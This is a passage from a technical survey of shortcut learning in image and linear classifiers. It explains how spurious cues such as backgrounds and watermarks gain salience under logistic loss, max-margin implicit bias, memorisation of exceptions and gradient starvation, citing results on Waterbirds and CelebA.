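Suppose the bird itself indicates the right label 92% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. Their saliences are 2.44, 2.94 and 2.20. Any two of these add up to more than the third, so the model always gives the answer that at least two cues support.

A weaker cue can prevail over the strongest one only when there are at least three cues. With only two experts, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out, the log-odds rule always follows the more reliable one and is right exactly as often as that expert. A model with only the bird and the background as cues would therefore follow the background whenever they disagreed. If a watermark is also present and supports the same answer as the bird, the two together can outweigh the background.

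In the training distribution, all three cues are right in 78.66% of the examples. The bird alone is wrong in 6.84%, the background alone in 4.14%, and the watermark alone in 8.74%. The model answers all of these correctly, so its accuracy is 98.4%, compared with 92% for a model that uses only the bird. Most of the benefit of the two shortcuts, the background and the watermark, comes from the 6.84% of examples in which they correct for the bird.

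The four flip groups have these margins when the core is intact. In this regime, a margin is also the log-odds the model assigns to the correct label, so it converts to a probability.

| Misleading shortcuts | Margin | Probability assigned to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 + 2.94 + 2.20 = 7.58 | 99.9% |
| Background | 2.44 − 2.94 + 2.20 = 1.70 | 84.5% |
| Watermark | 2.44 + 2.94 − 2.20 = 3.19 | 96.0% |
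| Both | 2.44 − 2.94 − 2.20 = −2.70 | 6.3% |

(The margins come from unrounded saliences.) If only one shortcut is misleading, the model becomes less confident but still identifies the bird correctly. When both are misleading, it misidentifies a bird that it would have identified correctly from the bird alone.

To outweigh both shortcuts, the core would need a salience above 5.14. The background is right 19 times for every time it is wrong, and the watermark 9 times, so the core would have to be right more than 19 × 9 = 171 times for every time it is wrong, a predictivity of at least 99.4%. Each additional independent shortcut with 90% predictivity multiplies the required odds by nine.

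### Why joint failures exceed the sum of single ones

In the example, the effects of misleading cues on the margin add up exactly. A misleading background lowers the margin by 5.89, twice its salience, because the background opposes the correct label instead of supporting it. A misleading watermark lowers the margin by 4.39, and the two together lower it by 10.28.

Losses in accuracy do not add up this way, because accuracy depends only on whether the margin is above zero. Either reduction alone leaves the model's starting margin of 7.58 positive, but the two together do not. With an intact core, accuracy therefore falls by 0 points when only the background or only the watermark misleads, and by 100 points when both do. If the core is also wrong in 8% of the test images, the losses are 8 points for either cue alone and 100 points for both. In both cases, adding the two separate losses would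 greatly underestimate the combined loss.

Real images also differ in how clearly they show the core feature, which makes the change less abrupt. If the margins in each group are normally distributed around the values in the table, with a standard deviation of 1.5, accuracy is 87% when the background misleads, 98% when the watermark misleads and 4% when both do. The losses are now 13, 2 and 96 points, so the joint loss is still more than six times the sum of the single ones. When Alavi put the average saliences of a network trained on bird photographs into the rule, every group had a positive margin, and the network's errors occurred on individual images with margins well below the average.

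A simulation of the linear model shows that adding up the separate effects of shortcuts can greatly underestimate their combined effect. Alavi fitted a classifier to a core with a predictivity of 0.9 and two usable shortcuts with predictivities of 0.8 and 0.75. (Training had made a third shortcut uninformative.) The error rate was 8.5% on ordinary data, 32.5% when the first shortcut was always misleading, and 28.0% when the second was. Adding both increases to the original rate gives 52%, but the error rate with both shortcuts misleading was 100%.

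The accuracy lost when two shortcuts mislead together does not always exceed the sum of the losses each causes alone. If one shortcut is strong enough to cause an error on every input, a second misleading shortcut can make the margin more negative but cannot lower accuracy further. The joint loss exceeds the sum by the most when the initial margin is large enough to keep the prediction correct if either shortcut misleads, but too small if both do.

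### Perfect cues: only magnitude counts

If no cue is ever wrong in the training data, the log-odds are infinite and the earlier formula no longer gives usable weights. Any weights that separate the two classes can reduce the loss further by growing, and the direction in which they grow is what matters. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, approaches the max-margin solution in this case. The next section explains why.

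That solution is easy to find when every cue is perfect. Multiplying any training input by its label gives the same list of numbers, $\beta = (a, b_1, \dots, b_k)$, so every example has the margin $w \cdot \beta$. Among weights of total length 1, this product is largest when $w$ points in the same direction as $\beta$. Each weight is then proportional to the cue's magnitude, and since salience is weight times magnitude,

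$$s_c = a^2, \qquad s_j = b_j^2$$

A cue's magnitude affects its salience through both the signal and the weight, so doubling the magnitude quadruples the salience. When the cues were noisy, doubling the magnitude changed nothing. Every cue here is 100% predictive, so predictivity cannot affect the ranking.

Take a core with magnitude 1 and two shortcuts with magnitudes 2 and 1.5. Their saliences are 1, 4 and 2.25. If only the stronger shortcut misleads, the margin is

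$$1 + 2.25 - 4 = -0.75$$

When only the stronger shortcut is misleading, the model makes an error even though the core feature is intact, was never wrong in training and agrees with the weaker shortcut. When only the weaker shortcut is misleading, the margin is 2.75 and the model answers correctly. When both are misleading, the margin is −5.25 and the model answers incorrectly. The stronger shortcut can cause errors alone once its magnitude exceeds the square root of 3.25, about 1.8. In this example, the accuracy lost when both shortcuts are misleading equals the sum of the losses from each alone, because the stronger shortcut alone already causes an error on every input in its group and the weaker one alone causes none.

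The danger is harder to detect when the cues are more evenly matched. In Alavi's example, the core has magnitude 1 and two shortcuts each have a salience of 0.8. Flipping either shortcut on a training image leaves a margin of 1, so no answer changes. Flipping both gives a margin of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which changes the answer. A researcher who changed one cue at a time and looked only at the model's answers would conclude that it used neither shortcut.

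Rescaling the input can change which cue prevails, because a cue's magnitude depends on how the input represents it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows that the max-margin classifier favours directions in which the data vary widely, and argues that spurious features tend to lie in such directions. It proposes whitening a network's internal activations, which gives them the same variance in every direction, before fitting a linear classifier to them.

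### Between the two regimes

Most real training sets fit neither description. Their shortcuts have exceptions, which rules out the second case, but large networks often classify every training example correctly, including the exceptions, which rules out the first. Two analyses from 2020 show how a linear classifier can classify every example correctly while still using a shortcut. Both use an equivalent form of the max-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

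In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), a single shortcut with magnitude $B$ and weight $w$ contributes $wB$ to the required margin of 1 on ordinary examples. The rest of the classifier has to contribute only $1 - wB$, so its weights can be smaller. On the exceptions, where the shortcut points to the wrong label, the rest of the classifier has to contribute $1 + wB$.

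*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) shows that a model with many inputs can meet this extra demand without using the core feature. Its proof constructs a classifier that gives the core feature a weight of zero, uses the less noisy shortcut for the majority, and fits each exception through random features specific to that example. The squared size of the weights is at most a constant plus a term proportional to the number of exceptions. When exceptions are rare, the weights can be small, so the search for small weights favours this classifier. Predictivity matters because it determines the number of exceptions, but the noise in each feature matters too, so neither of the simple salience formulas applies.

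### What the simple model leaves out

Of the assumptions, unlimited data causes the least trouble. Alavi compared the rule with classifiers fitted to finite samples of noisy cues, using 7,680 combinations of settings and flip groups for each sample size. The rule and the classifiers disagreed in 3.8% of cases with 1,000 training examples and in 0.39% with 100,000. With 100,000 examples, every disagreement occurred where the margin was within 0.1 of zero.

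Classes of unequal size require a small correction. If a share $\pi$ of the noisy training examples belongs to one class, the model learns a constant of size $|\log(\pi/(1-\pi))|$ that favours the more common class. This constant acts like an extra cue that always counts against the rarer class. If waterbirds made up 10% of the training set in the first example, every waterbird's margin would fall by 2.20. A misleading background alone would then cause an error, because the margin would drop from 1.70 to −0.50.

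Whether a cue's magnitude is squared depends on the training algorithm. Many networks train with Adam, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024), Adam leads a linear classifier to the largest margin for a given limit on its biggest single weight, whereas gradient descent leads to the largest margin for a given length of the whole weight vector. With perfect cues, Adam's weights can then all be equally large, and a cue's salience is its magnitude rather than the square. This reverses the outcome of the second example. The core and the weaker shortcut now outweigh the misleading stronger shortcut, since 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5. The model still fails when both shortcuts mislead.

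In practice, Adam includes a small constant for numerical stability, and earlier theory had concluded that with this constant Adam eventually reaches the same solution as gradient descent. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) found in experiments on handwritten digits that this would happen only after the loss fell below $10^{-7}$, and most training runs stop before then. Networks on standard benchmarks behave as the calculation suggests, though they are far from linear and the reason may be different. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports better worst-group accuracy with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

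Independence is a stronger assumption, since shortcuts in photographs often occur together. If two noisy shortcuts are each right 95% of the time and are independent, their saliences add up to 5.89. If the second merely duplicates the first, as waves might duplicate a beach, it adds no information and their combined salience is only 2.94. A core with a predictivity of 96% (3.18) would then outweigh both. Naive Bayes would count the evidence twice, but logistic regression avoids this by fitting the weights jointly. However, the data no longer determine how the 2.94 is divided between the two shortcuts. If gradient descent starts from weights of zero, the two weights grow in proportion to the magnitudes of the cues, so the shortcut with the larger signal receives the larger share. Magnitude can therefore matter even when the cues are noisy.

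The core may also be correlated with a shortcut in ways that the label does not explain. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses this case for models that predict a number instead of a class. It bounds how much a model uses the spurious feature. The bound depends on how independent that feature is of the core, and rises with the feature's largest variance in any direction. In one experiment, strengthening the penalty on large weights over a certain range reduced the ordinary test loss but increased the model's dependence on the spurious feature, so tuning the penalty by that loss would have made the shortcut problem worse.

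The largest simplification is linearity, because an additive score cannot represent a cue whose meaning depends on another cue. If the label is +1 whenever two numbers have the same sign and −1 otherwise (the "exclusive or" problem), neither number alone predicts the label, and a linear classifier learns to ignore both. Networks with nonlinear layers can learn the rule. Yet *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in a two-layer network, stochastic gradient descent prioritizes a simpler linear shortcut when the data contain one. A linear model cannot represent this competition because it cannot use such a core feature. Nonlinear networks may also rely on a shortcut only in some images, such as those with a small object, so one average salience per cue describes them poorly. However, when Alavi measured the effect of each shortcut on each image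 separately, the scores of deep networks were nearly additive.

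## Why a perfectly reliable core feature does not prevent shortcut use

In the bird task, the bird's appearance determines the label. Background information would not improve a predictor that recognised every bird, so the best predictor for the training distribution ignores the background and works equally well on any other mix of birds and backgrounds. ERM can reach zero loss with such a predictor. Yet the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds did badly on new images of waterbirds on land.

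A shortcut adds information when the core feature is sometimes wrong, and it takes a share of the weight when both features are always right. Neither explanation covers the case where the core feature is always right and the shortcut is sometimes wrong. Simplicity bias does not fully explain this case either. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that simplicity bias describes early training but does not explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later. Their explanation is based on the solution that gradient descent approaches if training continues long enough.

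### Why gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution

Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always lowers the logistic loss, so gradient descent keeps enlarging them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights nevertheless converges to that of the max-margin solution.

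The reason is the shape of the loss. For a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and an example's influence on the next training step shrinks at the same rate. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, making the weights ten times as large raises the margins to 10 and 20, and the first example then has about 22,000 times as much influence as the second. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction of the weights, and training continues until no change of direction can raise the smallest margin further.

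After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + r(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the smallest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder $r(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. Because $\log t$ grows so slowly, the remainder matters for a long time. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the error in the direction falls only as $1/\log t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weights while slowly rotating them. None of this holds for squared error, which has a minimum at finite weights.

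Convergence to the max-margin solution doesn't by itself produce shortcut use. Suppose the input consists of a core feature equal to the label and a shortcut of magnitude $B$ that is sometimes wrong. With weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, examples where the shortcut is right require $w_c + Bw_s \ge 1$, and examples where it is wrong require $w_c - Bw_s \ge 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. Even a single example where the shortcut is wrong therefore makes the max-margin classifier ignore it, however often it is right elsewhere. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* uses this example to show why real networks' reliance on shortcuts is puzzling.

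### Memorising the exceptions through noise

Puli and colleagues add noise to this example. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the shortcut $z$ equals $y$ with probability $\rho$ and $-y$ otherwise. The input has $d$ dimensions:

$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

The second entry is a perfect core feature. The vector $\delta$ contains $d-2$ numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, independently of the label.

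They trained a linear classifier with logistic loss on 1,000 examples, with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$. On the test data $\rho$ was 0.1, so the shortcut was usually wrong. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier got every training example right and the loss was around $10^{-9}$, but test accuracy was below 40%. Accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong. The classifier was using the shortcut for most examples and had memorised the training exceptions from their noise, which doesn't help it classify new exceptions.

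Their theorem gives conditions under which the max-margin solution behaves like this. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $k$ the number of exceptions among them. There are constants $N_0$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ such that if

$$n > N_0, \qquad 0 < k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1 k\log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

then, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, the shortcut's salience $Bw_z$ exceeds the core's salience $w_y$. Accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%.

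The proof compares the sizes of two kinds of classifier. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs $w_y = 1$, so its squared size is 1. A classifier that uses the shortcut can give ordinary examples a margin of 1 with a weight of only $1/B$, but each exception then has a margin of −1, and the noise has to add 2 to bring it up to 1.

It can do this cheaply. Let the noise weights be $\gamma$ times the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. An exception's own vector is part of that sum, and its product with itself is about $d$, so its margin rises by about $\gamma d$. For every other example the products are as often negative as positive and come to only about $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$. Setting $\gamma = 2/d$ corrects the exceptions, and the whole classifier has a squared size of about

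$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}$$

With 25 exceptions, 10,000 dimensions and $B = 20$, this is 0.0125, far below 1. A classifier that relies mainly on the core could also save weight by using noise, so beating 1 is not enough. The proof shows that any such classifier has a squared size of at least about $1/(4 + d/(10k))$, which is 0.023 in this example. The shortcut still wins. (These figures ignore random fluctuations, which the constants in the theorem allow for.)

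Those constants are very large. Working through the proof gives a $C_1$ of more than five million, so a dataset with 100 exceptions would need billions of dimensions. The experiment had about 100 exceptions and only 300 dimensions. Even under the rough formula, the shortcut classifier in the experiment has a squared size of 1.34, which is larger than that of a classifier using only the core feature. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiment, and something besides the max-margin limit may have contributed to the result.

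The experiment also shows that the failure doesn't require overparameterisation, which in a linear model means having more weights than training examples, since this classifier had 300 weights for 1,000 examples. The perfect core feature makes the data separable however few weights there are. The noise dimensions are needed only to fit the exceptions, so their number matters relative to $k$, not $n$. Puli and colleagues prove a corollary for $d < n$, but with the constants above it applies only if fewer than one example in 100 million is an exception.

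Penalising large weights did not solve the problem. In a version with 800 dimensions, a small penalty raised test accuracy to only about 50%, and larger penalties lowered it below the level reached with no penalty. A cue with ten times the magnitude needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so the penalty favours it. A two-layer network trained on 3,000 examples of such data also stayed below 40% accuracy, so the failure is not limited to linear models.

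### Why uniform margins remove the effect

A max-margin classifier must give every example a margin of at least 1, but the margins may differ. Ordinary examples can have large margins because the shortcut supports them, while the exceptions barely reach 1. Puli and colleagues prove that if all margins must be equal, and there are more examples than dimensions, the only solution uses only the core feature.

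The core feature always equals the label, so it gives every example the same margin. The shortcut raises some margins and lowers others, so a classifier that uses it can keep the margins equal only if the noise exactly cancels the shortcut's contribution on every example. This requires solving $n$ equations with fewer than $n$ adjustable weights. When the noise is random, there is no solution with probability 1. If there are more dimensions than examples, many classifiers have equal margins and this guarantee no longer holds.

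Losses designed to encourage such solutions start to rise again once a margin exceeds a threshold. Linear classifiers trained with these losses reached 100% test accuracy on the artificial data within 5,000 training passes.

### Geometric and statistical skews

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* identifies a property of real images that can have an effect similar to adding a separate list of random numbers to each image. The researchers trained max-margin classifiers on many random features of each image to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and found that the weights had to be larger when there were more training images. They did not explain this growth, but suspected that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images.

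As a result, fitting a few exceptions from the core features takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset. The classifier can save weight by using the shortcut for the majority and the core features mainly for the exceptions. The paper calls this imbalance a geometric skew. Let $q$ be the length of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions from the core features, divided by the length needed to fit all the examples. For a shortcut of magnitude 1, its weight satisfies

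$$1 - 2\sqrt{q} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} - 1$$

If $q = 0.01$, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the shortcut then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. If $q = 1$, the upper bound is zero and the classifier does not favour the shortcut.

Puli and colleagues object that a positive weight on the shortcut need not cause errors, because the core feature may still outweigh it. In one of their runs, with 200 dimensions, a linear classifier gave the shortcut some weight and still reached 100% test accuracy. They therefore compare the salience of the two features in their theorem.

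A statistical skew arises because training stops long before the direction of the weight vector has converged. In the example without noise, the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut, but gradient descent starts by using it. If the shortcut is right with probability $p$, the first step from zero changes its weight in proportion to $(2p-1)B$. Later steps have to reverse this change, but by then the gradients are small.

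The exponential loss $e^{-m}$ shows how long this takes. If $c$ and $s$ are the saliences of the core and the shortcut, the average loss is

$$p\,e^{-(c+s)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(c-s)}$$

For any value of $c$, the loss is lowest when $s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, half the log-odds of the shortcut being right. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, $s$ settles near 1.47 while $c$ continues to grow like $\log t$. When $c$ reaches 10, the shortcut still has 15% of the core's salience. Halving that share requires $c = 20$, which takes about 22,000 times as many steps. The core outweighs the shortcut in this simple case, but the model remains easier to mislead than the max-margin solution.

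To isolate the effect in neural networks, the researchers added an artificial shortcut to two copies of the same images, aligned with the label in one copy and opposed to it in the other. They then duplicated the aligned images until they outnumbered the opposed ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change which weights separate the data, so they create no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the shortcut, for both digits and photographs.

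Slow convergence of this kind may have contributed to the linear experiment of Puli and colleagues, where the max-margin argument by itself falls short.

### When overparameterisation matters

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* studies the case of a noisy core feature. A classifier that relies on this feature must memorise a fixed fraction of the training examples, so its squared size grows with $n$, whereas the shortcut classifier described earlier memorises only the exceptions. With enough noise dimensions, the max-margin solution then has an error rate of at least two thirds on its worst group. But because the core feature is imperfect, even the best predictor for the training distribution would use the shortcut, so this theorem does not explain shortcut use when the core feature is perfectly reliable.

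Reweighting, a common remedy, increases the influence of rare groups on the loss until every group counts equally. This forces a small model to find features that work for the exceptions to the shortcut, because it cannot memorise them. Reweighting fails in large models because they can memorise the exceptions, and once the data are separable, it leaves the max-margin solution unchanged. In experiments on CelebA with reweighting, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and the error rose above 60% for networks wide enough to fit all the training data, even though average error fell. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so using a smaller model gives no protection under plain ERM.

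| Account | Core feature | What leads to shortcut use | Overparameterised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puli and colleagues | Always right | Few exceptions, many noise dimensions per exception and a large shortcut signal | Not necessarily |
| Geometric skew | Always right | Exceptions need much smaller weights than the full dataset | Yes, in the linear experiments |
| Statistical skew | Always right | Training stops before the direction converges | Not necessarily |
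| *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* | Noisy | At least 2,000 ordinary examples per exception and a much cleaner shortcut | Yes |

Some benchmarks only approximately meet the assumption that the core feature is perfectly reliable. When Puli and colleagues trained a model on a balanced part of CelebA, where gender did not predict hair colour, its worst-group accuracy was only 89%. Many of its apparent errors were photographs of blond people whom the dataset labelled as not blond.

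### Are linear models biased towards available features?

Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks were almost unbiased even when the shortcut was far more amplified than the core feature. Puli and colleagues' linear classifier, however, relied heavily on a shortcut with ten times the core feature's magnitude. The set-ups explain how both results can hold, though this is an inference and not a finding of either paper.

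In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, both features were noisy and the classes overlapped. Each input had 100 dimensions but was a mixture of only two underlying numbers, so a linear model had no independent noise it could use to memorise exceptions. Alavi's result that magnitude cancels out for noisy cues fits this situation.

They also used a different loss, squared error, which for two equally common classes is lowest at the classifier given by linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method. That classifier was also their unbiased reference, so a fully trained linear network would have matched the reference at any amplification. Training to convergence with squared error would also remove the bias of a classifier trained on the data of Puli and colleagues. A classifier with a core weight of 1 and all other weights at zero has zero squared error on that data, and by the uniform-margin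 theorem it is the only one that does when examples outnumber dimensions.

The kernel analysis of Hermann and colleagues needs a separate explanation, because it assumes that the examples in each class lie close together, which makes the data separable. In their notation, the function it gives for a linear network is proportional to

$$\alpha_s^2\mu_s z_s + \alpha_c^2\mu_c z_c$$

Doubling a feature's amplification therefore quadruples its contribution, as in Alavi's formula for perfect cues. There is still no bias under the theorem's definition, because its sensitivity measure compares functions only after they are scaled to the same size. In the linear case, the rescaling used in the theorem multiplies the whole function by a constant, so both sensitivities are zero however unequal the two contributions are.

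A linear model can therefore still rely on an available shortcut. The bias depends on whether the data are separable, whether the model can memorise exceptions, and which loss it minimises. Training the same linear model on both kinds of data, once with each loss, would test this explanation directly.

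## How strong shortcuts are learned first and hold back other features

Training stops long before it reaches the max-margin solution, so a network's behaviour also depends on the order in which it learns cues. The order matters because all the cues in a picture share one training signal, and a cue learned early can use up most of it.

### How one cue reduces the signal for the others

With two classes, the logistic loss of an example with margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. In a linear classifier, gradient descent changes the weight of cue $j$ on account of that example in proportion to

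$$g(m)\,y\,x_j, \qquad g(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $y$ is the label and $x_j$ is the cue's value. The factor $g(m)$ is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label, and it is the same for every cue in the picture. It is 0.5 at the start of training. Once the background alone produces 99.9% confidence in the right answer, the factor is 0.001. The weights for the bird then receive 500 times less signal from this picture than they did at first, even if they have hardly changed.

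Suppose a linear classifier learns from two cues that always indicate the correct label, a background with magnitude 2 and a bird with magnitude 0.5. If only the bird were informative, its salience would reach 5.5 after 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.1, which corresponds to 99.6% confidence. When both cues are informative, the bird's salience reaches only 0.49 in the same number of steps, so the classifier would give the correct label a probability of just 62% on a picture without an informative background.

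In this linear example the background's salience is always 16 times the bird's. The shared signal holds the bird back but doesn't widen the ratio between the two. Hidden layers make things worse, because a feature's growth then depends on how far the network has already learned it. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, derived the speed of learning for a simplified case in which each class consists of one input $x$, repeated many times. If $u$ is the network's score for the correct class, it grows at the rate

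$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{1+e^{u}} \;\text{ with no hidden layer,} \qquad \frac{2\|x\|\,u}{1+e^{u}} \;\text{ with one.}$$

In the second formula, $u$ also appears in the numerator, so its growth compounds. Learning starts slowly, speeds up, and flattens once $e^u$ is large. The network reaches a given level of confidence sooner when the input is larger or the class is more common. If one feature has a small lead, compounding widens it until the network classifies the examples confidently, which leaves almost no training signal for the other features.

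### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues called this effect gradient starvation. Their theorem concerns two features that differ only in how common they are. Every example of one class contains the first feature, a share $f$ of them also contain the second, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Both are therefore perfectly reliable signs of the class. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure how strongly a hidden neuron responds to the two features, and $z$ is that neuron's output weight, the second response grows at the rate

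$$\frac{f z}{1+e^{z(w_1+w_2)}}$$

The first feature's weight is in the denominator, so learning the common feature slows the learning of the rare one. Suppose training stops when the network is at least $1-\delta$ confident about every example of the class. Under mild assumptions about the starting weights, its confidence on an input that contains only the second feature is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{f}}$$

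If the second feature occurs in a tenth of the examples and training continues until the network reaches 99.99% confidence, the limit is 72%. The formula allows 90% only if the network's confidence on the ordinary examples comes within about 3 in 10 billion of 100%.

In an extreme case with real photographs, Tachet des Combes and colleagues then brightened every training picture of a dog, darkened every training picture of a cat, and trained a standard network to tell the two apart. It correctly classified 100% of the training pictures and 100% of test pictures altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered test pictures, which is worse than guessing.

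They concluded that the network had not learned features such as whiskers, because brightness was so much more frequent. The result shows that brightness controlled the answers. But untouched photographs also vary in brightness, so a network that had learned something about whiskers could still have misclassified those photographs if brightness had more influence on its answers. Brightness also had the advantages of affecting the whole picture and taking very little computation to detect.

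### Strength, coupling and the conditions for starvation

A theory of starvation needs a measure of strength that covers more than frequency. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki and colleagues, derives one for very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their parameters. Let $\Phi$ be a table with one row for each training example and one column for each parameter. Each entry gives the effect of a small change in that parameter on the output for that example. The researchers multiply each row by the example's label and apply the singular value decomposition, which splits a table into perpendicular patterns:

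$$Y\Phi = U S V^{\top}$$

Here $Y$ holds the labels. Each pattern counts as a feature. Its strength is its singular value $s_j$ in the matrix $S$, and its weight in example $i$ is the entry $u_{ij}$ of $U$. A singular value can be large because many examples share the pattern or because the pattern has a large effect on the output, so Hermann and colleagues objected that the definition mixes predictivity with availability.

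These mathematical features may not match the cues a person would name. In a linear model with two cues that are never wrong, every row of $Y\Phi$ is the same, so the decomposition yields a single feature that contains both cues.

The network's response to feature $j$, written $z_j$, is the sum of its margins on all examples, weighted by $u_{ij}$. Training with a penalty $\kappa$ on large weights ends at

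$$z_j^* = \frac{s_j^2}{\kappa}\sum_i u_{ij}\,g_i^*$$

where $g_i^*$ is the probability that the trained network still gives to the wrong label on example $i$. The response to a feature thus depends on its own strength and on how much error remains in the examples that contain it. If feature 1 becomes stronger, the margins of its examples rise and their remaining error falls. When the same examples also contain feature 2, the response to feature 2 can fall, although nothing about feature 2 has changed. *Gradient Starvation* uses this as its definition. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

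$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

The paper proves that this happens when feature 1 is stronger than feature 2 and the two are coupled, meaning that they occur in the same examples. Without coupling, each feature has its own examples and the network learns it independently of the other. The proof covers two features with weak coupling in a linearised network. It establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. The researchers expect the effect to be harmful mainly when the strengths are very unequal.

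A slight change in the data can be enough for one feature to hold back another. In a small experiment, researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, switching to Adam and adding common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

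If confident scores cause starvation, keeping the scores small should reduce it. The researchers replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, which in their theory removes the coupling. On CelebA, a variant of this penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. The variant had four settings to tune, two for each class, so tuning may explain some of the gain. Still, the result fits the findings of Puli and colleagues, whose losses also discourage margins from growing without limit.

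### A shortcut in competition with a rule the network must build

In these theories, a network can use the features by weighting quantities that exist before training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, instead analyses a core feature that the network has to construct. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is always +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

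A network with one hidden layer can solve the task with four neurons, one for each combination of the first two numbers. A neuron only needs a weight on the third number to use the shortcut. Each training step uses new examples, so the network cannot reduce its loss by memorising the exceptions. Any reliance on the shortcut must therefore have a cause other than the memorisation that Puli and colleagues describe.

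The analysis divides training into three phases. In the table, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\theta$ is the size of the starting weights, and the phase lengths leave out constant factors.

| Phase | Number of steps | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\log d / d}$ | Each neuron's shortcut weight takes the same sign as its output weight |
| Ib | $\frac{1}{\eta}\log\log d$ | The shortcut weights grow exponentially |
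| II | $\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{\log d}{\log\log d}+\log\frac{1}{\theta}\right)$ | The shortcut grows more slowly and suppresses the core |

Phase Ia is very short. The starting weights are random, so some neurons with a positive output weight have a negative weight on the shortcut. These neurons push the answer the wrong way, and training reverses them.

In phase Ib, each step increases a neuron's shortcut weight $w_s$ by about $\eta(|w_s|+\theta)$. Its core weights grow by a similar formula, but the constant term is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms. This term is smaller because a neuron learns about the core only from inputs on which its core weights decide whether it switches on, and there are few of these while those weights are tiny. The shortcut's correlation with the label, by contrast, affects every neuron from the first step. The shortcut and core weights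 compound at similar rates, so the shortcut's early lead becomes very large. By the end of the phase, the network's answer on nearly every input is the third number.

Most of the training takes place in phase II. The margins are now close to some number $\gamma$ on ordinary examples and $-\gamma$ on exceptions. The shortcut weight changes by about

$$\eta\,w_s\left(1-\lambda-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\right)$$

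per step, so its growth slows as $\gamma$ rises. The growth of the core weights shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-\gamma}$. This is gradient starvation again, but here it prevents the network from building a feature as well as from weighting it.

According to the main theorem, accuracy at the end of phase II approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions as the input length $d$ grows. By then the network has seen as many examples, up to logarithmic factors, as it would need to learn the core if there were no shortcut. The theorem does not cover longer training. It also requires an extreme correlation, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the share of exceptions must shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. Only phase II needs this condition, and the account of how the shortcut gains its lead also holds for a constant share of exceptions.

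### Why exceptions can rescue the core feature

Exceptions matter so much because starvation does not affect them. A network that follows the shortcut is confidently wrong about every exception, so $g(m)$ is close to 1 for exceptions and close to 0 for all other examples. The total contribution of the exceptions is still negligible if they are extremely rare, but if they make up a fixed share of the data, it eventually becomes as large as that of all the ordinary examples combined.

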